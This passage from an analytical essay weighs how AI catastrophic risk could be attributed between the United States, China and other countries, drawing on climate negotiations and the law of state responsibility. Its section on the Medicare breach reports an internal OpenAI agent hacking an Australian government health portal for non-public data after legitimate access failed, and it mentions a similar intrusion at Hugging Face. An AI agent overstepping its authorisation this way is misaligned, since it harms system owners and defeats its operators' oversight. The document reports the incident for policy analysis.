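By one estimate, the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%. The United States therefore has about five times as much as China in total, and about 21 times as much per person. An American official will probably quote the total ratio and a Chinese official the per-person ratio.

Climate negotiators have disagreed for decades about whether to count emissions by country or by person, whether to count past emissions, who benefits, who can afford to act, and whether poorer countries have a right to catch up. The same five questions arise for AI, but the answers are sometimes different.

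### Five questions of fairness

*Total or per head.* Comparing countries' total risk suits a treaty meant to reduce that risk, because a frontier model is equally dangerous whether 5 million or 1.4 billion people live in the country that trained it. The argument for comparing risk per head is that borders are accidents of history. If the United States split into two countries, each would have about half the old total, but the overall risk would be unchanged.

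But per-person figures can be odd for small countries. The imaginary data centre in the United Arab Emirates would hold 0.5% of the world's compute. With about 11 million people, the country would have more than four times China's compute per person from that site alone, even though an American company owns it and an Indian firm uses it. Per-person figures make most sense for gradual loss of human influence and much less for loss of control, where a few thousand engineers make the decisions.

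*Past or current activity.* Much of the carbon dioxide that a country emitted decades ago is still in the air, which is the main reason for counting past emissions. Compute doesn't accumulate like this, since a chip scrapped in 2020 adds nothing to the risk today. A fair count of the past would therefore leave out old hardware and include only lasting contributions, such as published research and open-weight models. One objection to counting the past is that early researchers could hardly have foreseen where their work would lead. Another is that it makes latecomers look less responsible, though they may now be adding to the risk fastest.

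The choice matters even over three years. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai lists 61 top models from the United States and 15 from China in 2023, then 40 and 15 in 2024. Stanford counted 50 and 30 for 2025. If these counts are comparable, the United States made 63% of the two countries' top models in 2025 but 72% over the three years.

*Who receives the benefits.* It seems fair that people who profit from a risky activity should pay for the risk, especially when others share the danger. But it is hard to tell who benefits. The United States has 96% of combined US and Chinese private AI investment, so American investors may collect most of the profits, while China has 72% of the two countries' AI users. Benefits are also a poor measure of danger, since a country that uses AI mainly to read X-rays could gain a lot while adding almost nothing to catastrophic risk.

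*Capacity to act.* Asking the most capable countries to do the most will probably prevent the most harm, since few governments could test a frontier model. Used alone, though, this criterion would penalize countries for building capacity, because a country that builds a good testing institute would owe more than an equally rich country that doesn't.

Capacity includes bargaining power as well as money and expertise. In his foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that many countries in the global south have the legal skill to regulate AI but lack bargaining power, because they depend on foreign technology that they cannot yet replace.

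*A right to develop.* Poorer countries start far behind. According to the World Internet Conference, Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and relative to income, AI processors often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones. Rules that freeze the present distribution of computing power would favour those who acquired it first.

A right to use AI is easier to defend than a right to build the most dangerous kind. Some calculations of climate responsibility make allowances for basic needs, and a clinic in Nairobi that uses AI to diagnose tuberculosis has a similar claim. A company that trains a model beyond the current frontier exposes people in every other country to the risk, and its home country's poverty doesn't make that acceptable. This distinction matters most for China, which counts as a developing country under the climate treaty.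 China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) also calls China a developing country, while celebrating its high place in an AI ranking.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The climate treaty of 1992 combines several of these criteria in one principle, common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to protect the climate, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries had binding targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 softened this division by letting each country set its own target.

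The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, proposed something similar for AI in a November 2025 publication. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. They and their co-authors object that developing countries often bear heavy compliance burdens under rules they had little say in. They note that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

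They propose setting each country's duties by its level of development, technological capacity and governance foundation. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. Poorer countries would get help, such as special AI funds from the World Bank and regional development banks, and debt relief if they met targets for building technical capacity. An appendix cites the climate principle and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents.

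The proposal's writing group is mostly Chinese, and China would gain from the proposed lighter duties for developing countries. But the proposal isn't simply self-serving, because it would place the heaviest duties on leading developers, including Chinese companies.

The three criteria can conflict, and the proposal gives them no weights. China is a middle-income country with great technological capacity, while the United Arab Emirates is rich but builds few leading models. China would owe less than the Emirates if judged by level of development, but far more if judged by technological capacity.

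Lighter duties are also riskier for AI than for climate. If a small country skips its emission cuts, the world warms slightly more than planned, but if it skips AI safety checks, careless developers or attackers may move there. Zeng and his co-authors recognise this weakest-link problem, which they call the "barrel effect". Their plan to share technology with latecomers could make it worse by increasing the number of countries able to build or misuse powerful models, although they ask for the sharing to be secure and controlled.

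It would be safer for countries to pay different amounts than to follow different safety rules. Every state that hosts a frontier developer or a very large data centre would follow the same rules, and richer states would cover more of the cost of inspections. The proposed funds would fit such a system, but a Kyoto-style exemption for developing countries would not.

### Why other countries are not mere bystanders

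A calculation that assigns nearly all the risk to the United States and China can make everyone else look irrelevant. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have a large influence on whether AI causes a catastrophe. They give four reasons:

- These countries could host the supercomputers or cloud data centres that train highly capable AI. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them in the world's top 500.
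- Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and some of the raters work in these countries, so local governments could regulate the work.
- Someone in one of these countries could take an open-weight model and adapt it into something dangerous.
- Countries of the global south have often shaped international rules. In climate talks, for example, many of them argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. If they came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, safety rules would be harder to agree.

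The first reason has held up well, since Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The second reason depends on developers continuing to need human raters. All four reasons concern what these countries could allow, prevent or influence, so they are better evidence of the countries' leverage than of a large share in the risk. India's 18 supercomputers would hardly change its share of world compute, but its government could matter a lot in negotiations.

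People in these countries also have a claim that does not depend on their contribution. Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of the compute and 79% of the people whom human extinction would kill.

### Credit for safeguards

Two countries with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in how careful they are. If an attribution leaves this out, neither country can reduce its share by taking precautions. A simple correction is to multiply each country's activity by the fraction of the danger that remains after its safeguards.

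The Delphi study suggests how large the correction could be. By its experts' estimates, pragmatic precautions would leave about 56% of the risk of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. Assume that this would also hold for a single country, and that only American developers took the precautions. The United States made 62.5% of the two countries' notable models in 2025, so its share after credit would be

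62.5 × 0.56 / (62.5 × 0.56 + 37.5) = 48%

The credit alone would make China the larger contributor. Each government would therefore have a strong motive to exaggerate its safeguards, so the credit should depend on test results, not promises.

Safety tests under normal conditions aren't enough. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned good safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its defences. For misuse, the results of those attempts are the relevant ones. Open-weight models should get little credit against misuse even if they pass such tests, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

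Outsiders also have less information about AI developers than they did in 2024. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Nearly all leading developers publish capability test results, but Stanford HAI finds that they report safety and fairness results much less consistently.

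Safety research is harder to credit to a country than safeguards on a particular model. If an American laboratory publishes a way to detect deception in AI systems and a Chinese company adopts it, both countries can claim the same reduction in risk. One solution is to credit China for the lower risk of its own models and to recognise the American contribution when countries divide the cost of safety research.

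Some people may oppose any credit for safeguards, because a country could double its frontier training and claim that better safeguards offset the added risk. Publishing each country's share before and after credit would at least make such a claim visible.

### What national AI indices measure

A national score for AI policy seems like a convenient measure of safeguards. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives 135 countries a score out of 100, and the average is about 35. The Global Center on AI Governance, the think tank behind the index, lists the scores in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Norway came first, the United States scored 53.34 and China scored 43.58.

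Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring method in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*. The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and government use of AI. Within each, government policy counts for 60%, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and broader national conditions for 30%. Local researchers gathered the evidence on policy and civil society, which covers November 2023 to September 2025 and therefore excludes all the incidents of 2026.

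Very little of the score concerns catastrophic risk. Policy on the safety and security of AI is one of four policy topics in its dimension, so it makes up

0.2 × 0.6 / 4 = 3%

of the total. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources is one of two national conditions in another dimension, and it also makes up 0.2 × 0.3 / 2 = 3%.

The index aims to measure whether governments are protecting human rights as AI spreads, and it does this reasonably well. A binding law earns more points than a guideline, and evidence that a government is carrying out its policies adds more. But Adeleke and colleagues state that they don't assess whether the policies work. They also don't assess AI companies or individual systems. If a law exempts defence and security, its points for that topic fall by only 10%, although such an exemption could matter a great deal for the risk of war.

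Government misuse of AI also has a limited effect on the score. Researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable uses, such as biometric surveillance, in 35 countries. Each documented case lowers a country's score, but the total reduction can't exceed 10%, so a country that would otherwise score 60 keeps at least 54. Adams and colleagues concede that "a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well".

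South Sudan came last with 4 points. Its government has almost no AI policy, but the country also contributes almost nothing to catastrophic AI risk because it has no frontier developers. A country with several frontier developers can have good rules and still be dangerous. Governments may write more rules because they have a dangerous industry to regulate.

Other indices have similar limits. The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation Index) compares how countries govern AI. A World Internet Conference chart drawn from it shows documented AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Stanford HAI reports only 233 incidents for 2024, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Another index on the AGILE website, the Global Index for AI Safety, covers 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on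 AI safety. Signing a declaration is easy and shows little about what happens inside a laboratory.

Composite scores also depend on small judgments that few readers see. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a country 4 points for signing the statement from the 2025 Paris summit on AI and 3 for declining to sign, because several governments that refused gave reasons and were actively engaged. Another scorer could just as reasonably give zero for a refusal.

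The United States can therefore do well or badly depending on the index. It ranked first and China second in the July 2026 index from a centre at Fudan University, as China Daily reported. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the country was in the middle of an annual ranking of democratic and rights-based AI policy. These results don't contradict each other, because the indices measure different things, but none of them measures the chance of a catastrophe.

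### A trial calculation

The calculation below uses the proportional rule because the more careful rules need a reliable risk function, which nobody has. The results show how much the methodological choices matter, not how dangerous each country is.

| Input | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Research (AI papers) | 12% | 29% | 59% |
| Deployment (people using generative AI) | 7% | 19% | 74% |

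The research row assumes that papers with no known country are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest. The deployment row divides each country's generative AI users, about 58 million in the United States and 150 million in China, by a world total of roughly 800 million. That total assumes that 15.1% of about 5.3 billion working-age people use generative AI.

The equal-weights figure is the average of the three rows, which for the United States is (75 + 12 + 7) / 3 = 31%. The frontier calculation uses the number of notable models from each country in 2025 (50 and 30). It leaves out the rest of the world, which accounts for very little of the compute used to train leading models.

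| Method | United States | China | Rest of the world | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Equal weights | 31% | 21% | 48% | 1.5 |
| Frontier models only | 62.5% | 37.5% | Not counted | 1.7 |

The per-head version divides each share by the country's share of the world's population. The United States has about 340 million people, China 1.42 billion and the rest of the world 6.44 billion. A figure of 1 means a country's people contribute the world average per head.

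| Method, per head | United States | China | Rest of the world | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 18.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Equal weights | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Frontier models only | 15.1 | 2.2 | Not counted | 7 |

Choosing equal weights means assuming that a third of the danger comes from the number of people who use AI, which is why countries that build almost none of the leading models end up with 48% of the risk. Equal weights might suit gradual loss of human influence, but the frontier row is more sensible for loss of control. Even that row counts every notable model as equally dangerous. The earlier formula based on China's seven-month lag gave the United States from 55% to 92% of the two countries' risk, depending on how fast danger grows with capability.

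The order of the arithmetic can also change the result. With equal weights, the United States has 31 points and China 21, so the United States has 60% of their combined total. Someone interested only in these two countries might instead drop the rest of the world before averaging. The American share of the two countries' total is then 83% for compute, 29% for papers and 28% for users, which average 47%, so China is ahead with the same inputs and weights. This happens because the two countries have 90% of the world's compute but only 26% of its AI users, so dropping everyone else first makes the user figures count for much more.

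The ranking also depends on the weights. If research and deployment have equal weight, the United States leads China in the three-input version as long as compute's weight is above about 19%. Newer data would widen the gap, since the United States received 72% of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10%. That is about 7 times as much in total and 30 times as much per person.

The American figure per person is higher than the Chinese one in every version above, by a factor of about 4 to 30, but counting only patents would put China ahead. The result also depends on the proportional rule, which doesn't account for how careful each country is or how much their rivalry adds to the danger.

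### Signs that an attribution is unsound

- It gives a single number without a range. The trial calculation put the American share of the world's risk at 31% by one method and 75% by another, so a figure such as "58%" means little unless the reader can see how far it moves when the method changes.
- It does not state its weights. Any score that combines several measures has weights, even if the person who made it only took an average.
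- Its baseline favours the author's country. An American author might assume that China would replace any AI work the United States gave up, and a Chinese author might count only per head. It's worth redoing the calculation with the baseline that the other side would choose.
- It presents inputs as risk. "The United States has 75% of the compute" is an estimate that someone can check, while "the United States causes 75% of the danger" adds the assumption that every chip is equally dangerous.

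## What international law says about a state's share of responsibility

None of the percentages in the trial calculation would make a state legally responsible for anything. In law, attribution is a yes-or-no question of whether an act counts as the state's own. Climate scientists who attribute a heatwave, by contrast, estimate how much each cause contributed to it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, distinguished the two meanings in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*.

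A state is responsible for its own conduct when that conduct breaks one of its international obligations. The judges stressed that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself, but that a state commits a wrong if it breaks its duty to protect the climate from them. By the same reasoning, hosting most of the world's compute would not be wrongful in itself.

### When an act counts as the state's own

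The standard rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Four of the articles matter most for AI.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
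|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies | An army uses a commercial model to choose targets |
| 5 | Bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company runs automated border checks for the government |
| 8 | People who act on its instructions or under its direction or control | Hackers use a chatbot to attack a foreign ministry on an intelligence agency's orders |
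| 11 | People whose conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government declares a private group's cyberattack to be its own and keeps it going |

The test of control in Article 8 is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua. It held the United States responsible for that support but did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the United States had not effectively controlled the operations in which they took place.

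A private laboratory's work normally falls outside all four articles. Companies such as OpenAI and Moonshot AI decide what to train and when to release it, and a government does not direct a company's work merely by licensing it, subsidising it or buying from it. State ownership alone is not enough either, which matters for China. The work would fall within the articles if a government ordered a particular training run or put a laboratory under military command. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* also does not cover the responsibility of companies and other non-state bodies. An accident at a private laboratory could therefore kill people abroad without anyone having broken these rules, unless a state had failed in a duty of its own.

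Legal attribution can give a very different result from assigning incidents to the developer's country. The model behind the surveillance platform in Mali was American, but if the consultant built the platform on the intelligence service's instructions, building it was Mali's conduct. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, China's responsibility depends on whether Chinese officials directed the hackers.

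Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it acted itself. The chip supplier in the earlier example had the largest Shapley share, 42%, but ordinary sales to private companies would not meet this test. Selling chips to a government that it knew was about to use them in an unlawful attack might meet it.

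Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows an injured state to hold each state responsible when several are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state can't recover more than it lost, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim from the others. Suppose A and B jointly operate a military AI system that unlawfully causes $90 million of damage in a third country. That country could pursue A, B or both, but it could not collect more than $90 million in total.

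Like the removal rule, Article 47 allows states' responsibilities to add up to more than 100%, but it caps total compensation at 100% of the damage. It has no formula for how A and B should then divide the cost between them. Shapley shares could be useful there.

Two governments that each fail to supervise their own laboratories commit separate wrongs, even if the failures combine to cause one disaster. Article 47 does not cover that case, which is closer to what most people fear from an AI race.

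### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A state can be responsible for harm caused by private people if it failed to take the steps it should have taken to prevent that harm. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

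The climate opinion sets a more demanding standard, requiring states to use all means at their disposal to prevent activities within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state can breach it by not making a proper effort, even before any harm occurs. A government that took every reasonable precaution would not be in breach even if a disaster followed.

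The judges rejected some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for what private companies emit. They said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the companies, so the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise". This reasoning offers the most promising legal route for AI because it does not require proof that a government controlled a laboratory.

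If the same standard applied to AI, a state that hosts frontier developers would probably have to:

- pass safety laws and enforce them, with inspectors who understand the systems;
- follow the scientific evidence, so that it could not plead ignorance of a danger that researchers had described;
- require risk assessments before large training runs and internal tests, as well as before release;
- notify and consult other countries that a system might seriously harm.

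The judges treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in how much due diligence requires of it. The United States and China would therefore have to do more than a country with one small laboratory. This brings the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into general international law without requiring anyone to calculate each state's percentage share.

They also said that granting exploration licences and subsidising fossil fuels may amount to a failure to protect the climate. Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost, including on fossil fuel production. By analogy, a country that supplied AI to the world could not place all the responsibility on the countries where people used it. A government that subsidised data centres without safety conditions would be open to the same criticism.

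It is uncertain whether the standard applies to AI. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and the harm from an AI system that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen is not clearly environmental. The 1949 rule is more general, but it requires knowledge, which a government could deny if it had never asked its developers for test results. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that every state must assess and supervise existential technologies, but this is a scholarly argument that states have not agreed to.

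### Many contributors and one harm

The climate opinion is also the best available guide to how international judges would treat a harm with many contributors. The court held that a state can be responsible without having caused any damage, but that reparation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury.

The court divided the question of causation in two. Science can often show whether climate change caused an event or trend, but how much of the damage is due to a particular state has to be settled case by case. Some governments had argued that nobody could ever show a causal link for climate change, and others that judges should presume one. The court rejected both positions.

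A state cannot escape responsibility merely because other states or other causes contributed to the harm. The judges observed that it is scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to past and present emissions. An injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing the rest.

When the exact damage is uncertain, judges can in exceptional cases award a lump sum within the range the evidence supports. They did this in 2022, ordering Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for war damage. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The climate opinion endorses dividing responsibility among several actors in suitable cases but gives no method for doing so.

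Several of these points apply to AI. The most useful is that a state remains responsible for harm that others also helped cause, which weakens the defence that "if we stop, they will build it anyway". A government that had failed to supervise its laboratories could not escape responsibility by pointing to a careless rival, though the rival's part in the harm might reduce the compensation the government owed.

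Frontier AI has no treaty comparable to the climate treaties, with their targets, plans and reports. The judges said that a state's compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it substantially meets its customary duties too. They also held that the ordinary rules of responsibility still apply, even though governments agreed in 2015 that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage would give no basis for liability. Without an agreed standard for AI, judges would have to decide for themselves what a reasonable government does, perhaps by looking at the practice of the more careful ones.

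There is no catastrophic AI harm to measure and no accepted way of tracing one to a country. Climate science can often answer the first half of the causal test, but for AI that half would be as difficult as the second. These gaps would matter most in a claim for compensation. A claim that a state had failed to regulate would still need an agreed standard of care, but not a measured harm.

### The Medicare breach

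Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

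OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The victim was mainly the Australian state. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data on health spending and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was not particularly sensitive. The government closed the portal and moved its contents to more secure systems. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) lists three other agencies that may have been affected, two of them run by individual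 Australian states.

OpenAI had to answer for the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The company apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). In October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

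The Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent broke no current law, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report reposted by HeadTopics.

In November the Australian government responded by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promising a regulator that could test models and impose penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Albanese presented incident reporting as mandatory, but the recommendation asks the government only to "consider" this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog that quotes the text.

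Australia seems to have made no claim against the United States. These accounts mention complaints only to OpenAI, though Australia may have protested privately to Washington. At the United Nations, Albanese used the breach to argue for common standards. Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of frontier models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026)).

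A claim by Australia against the United States would probably have failed. OpenAI ran the agent for its own evaluation, and nothing suggests that the US government directed the work or adopted it afterwards, so the breach was not legally an act of the United States. Australia could have argued instead that the United States had failed to regulate its developers, but it would have had to show that due diligence covers AI, that the United States could have foreseen this kind of intrusion, and that the harm was serious enough to count.

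Foreseeability would be easier to prove in a future case. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which did the most to alert governments to this behaviour, came in July, a month after the Medicare breach. If an American agent did the same thing in 2027, the US government could hardly claim that it had no warning.

Australia also had political reasons to deal with the company, since Albanese was trying to attract AI investment. It received something like the remedies that one state can owe another, but from a private company. OpenAI's apology resembles what lawyers call satisfaction, and its new monitoring resembles a guarantee against repetition. Counting incidents by developer attributes the breach entirely to the United States, but no one has shown that the United States has any legal responsibility for it.

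### When nobody is left to compensate

In the climate opinion, the judges repeat a 1928 rule that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". That would be impossible after human extinction, because there would be no injured state, no court and nobody to pay. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that even a catastrophe most people survived could cause more damage than any single state could repair.

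Tran, of the London School of Economics, compares how other fields compensate people for large or cross-border harm, including vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran uses Louis Pauly's classification, which sorts risks by their complexity and by how long the response takes.

| | Quick response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Clear victims and losses, such as many errors by chatbots | Nuclear accidents |
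| High complexity | Global financial crises | Environmental degradation |

Private insurers cope best with the top row, though the state often has to cover losses above a ceiling after a nuclear accident. Governments have a strong incentive to cooperate in a financial crisis because the harm from delay is obvious, but they have much less reason to hurry when harm is slow and diffuse. An AI-started war would belong with financial crises, and gradual loss of human influence would belong with environmental degradation.

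Tran thinks several ideas might transfer to AI, including strict liability (which makes someone pay without proof of fault), compensation funds that many parties pay into, and liability channelling. Under the nuclear treaties, channelling means that victims generally claim from the plant's operator, even if another company supplied the faulty part. Applied to AI, it would avoid the attribution problem by making the developer pay, so nobody would need to work out the chip supplier's share.

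Tran argues that public spending is harder to justify for insuring private AI companies than for compensating vaccine injuries, because vaccination benefits the public. Tran also thinks rivalry between states makes a shared fund unlikely, and does not propose a specific institution.

A compensation scheme could help prevent extinction only by changing behaviour beforehand. Having to pay compensation afterwards would not deter a developer that expects either to succeed or to kill everyone. Insurance premiums or payments into a fund could still deter it, especially if careless developers paid more, because they are due in advance.

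The legal duties that matter for extinction are therefore the ones that apply before any harm occurs. According to the climate opinion, a state in breach must stop the wrongful conduct and may have to guarantee that it won't happen again, whether or not the conduct has caused damage. The judges also held that the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states, so even an uninjured state can demand that another comply. Humanity's survival is at least as much a common interest as the atmosphere, but states could make the same demand about AI only if there were an established duty to control dangerous AI, and there isn't one.

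The demand would also need a court that could hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The court can give an advisory opinion without their consent, but the opinion wouldn't bind them. The UN General Assembly, which requested the climate opinion in 2023, could ask the court what due diligence requires of a state that hosts frontier developers.

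## Effects of attribution on international cooperation

No court is likely to divide AI risk between the United States and China, so published estimates of each country's share would matter mainly through how governments used them. A government could use them to work out what it owes, or use them against a rival.

### How attribution can do harm

The United States and China can each pick the measure that attributes more of the risk to the other. A Chinese official can cite American compute, and an American official can cite China's 150 million AI users. Negotiators might settle on a fair formula if they had to choose it before seeing the results, but the data are public, so each government can calculate its share of the risk under a formula before agreeing to it.

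Attribution can also penalize countries for reporting problems openly. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting new variants. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples from before the announcement, so the variant was already present outside South Africa. An AI company that reports an agent's escape before its rivals report theirs would be in a similar position, and so would its home country.

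Fear of liability gives governments another reason to know less. Their lawyers may advise them to stay out of any joint study that could publish a figure, because an injured state could cite the figure in a later claim.

National shares of AI risk could also strengthen the belief that countries are in a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argue that merely talking about a race can do harm, because people who believe they are in one may cut corners on safety and find it harder to discuss shared risks with the other side. A table of national shares resembles a league table, and while some readers would see a share of 75% as a danger to reduce, others would see it as a lead to protect. Eric Xu's advice that Chinese developers speed up until they can feel the risks shows how someone might react to a low share.

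An overestimate of a rival's weapons has contributed to an American arms buildup before. In the late 1950s, American intelligence officers forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably four. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years, though the forecast was only one of the reasons.

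### How attribution can help

Sharing costs is the most practical use of attribution, and states already share some costs by formula. After an oil tanker spill, victims can claim compensation from an international fund. The fund charges companies in member countries in proportion to the oil they receive by sea, whether or not their oil was on the tanker.

In 1998, the European Union's 15 members divided up a joint promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 8%. Luxembourg accepted a cut of 28% and Germany one of 21%, while Portugal could raise its emissions by 27%. Researchers at Utrecht University had given the governments a starting point by calculating what emissions limits each country's power stations, heavy industry and households could meet. These governments had already agreed on the total and had common institutions to enforce the result, whereas the United States and China have no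 agreed total for AI and no common institutions to enforce one.

Governments can also share costs without attributing risk. UN members pay for the regular budget largely according to national income, with the United States paying 22% and China about 20%. If the two countries split a bill for AI inspections in the same proportions, the United States would pay about 52%, compared with 83% if they split it by compute. Rich countries used the UN scale to divide contributions to the fund that helps poorer countries stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, although they could have paid according to the damage each had done.

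Shares can also show which countries an agreement has to include. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised states that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36%, pulled out, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

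An AI treaty could have a similar clause based on compute. With the United States at 75%, China at 15% and everyone else at 10%, a threshold of two thirds would let the treaty take effect without China. Only a threshold above 85% would require both countries to join, which would give each a veto.

Third, attribution could help answer the charge that a deal is unfair. If the United States proposed that everyone stop training larger models, Chinese officials could reply that it only wanted to lock in its lead. An accepted estimate that American developers create most of the risk at the frontier could support a deal in which they give up more or pay more. It might also help each government persuade its own public that the other side was doing its share. This would work only if both publics accepted the estimate, and climate negotiators have had trouble winning that kind of acceptance.

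### Climate talks and the question of who pays

Climate negotiators have had little success turning countries' past contributions to warming into obligations. No climate treaty has used the Brazilian Proposal's method to set a target. Negotiators did turn the proposal's fund for developing countries into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in poorer ones.

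The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from binding emissions limits, partly because they had contributed little to past emissions. The exemption helped to keep out the United States, the largest contributor. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The senators also objected to the economic cost, so a different division of obligations might not have won them over.

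By the Paris conference in 2015, the dispute was about paying for damage that was already unavoidable. Small island states wanted the agreement to cover it. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, said that Congress would never accept a version that created a legal remedy. The compromise kept the article on loss and damage but ruled out liability. When they joined the agreement, several Pacific island states declared that they were not giving up their rights under the general law of state responsibility.

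Excluding liability probably made it easier to agree on money. In 2022 governments decided to create a fund for loss and damage, and a year later countries had pledged about $700 million. Because payment was voluntary, rich countries could join the fund at very little cost. Germany and the United Arab Emirates each promised $100 million, although Germany has contributed far more to past warming. Developing countries' losses could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, according to one widely cited estimate, and the first pledges come to about a quarter of 1% of the lower figure.

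### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The argument over where COVID-19 began is closer to what might follow an AI disaster, because it concerned one event, one suspected country and evidence that the country's government controlled. In March 2020 Donald Trump called the virus "Chinese", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan.

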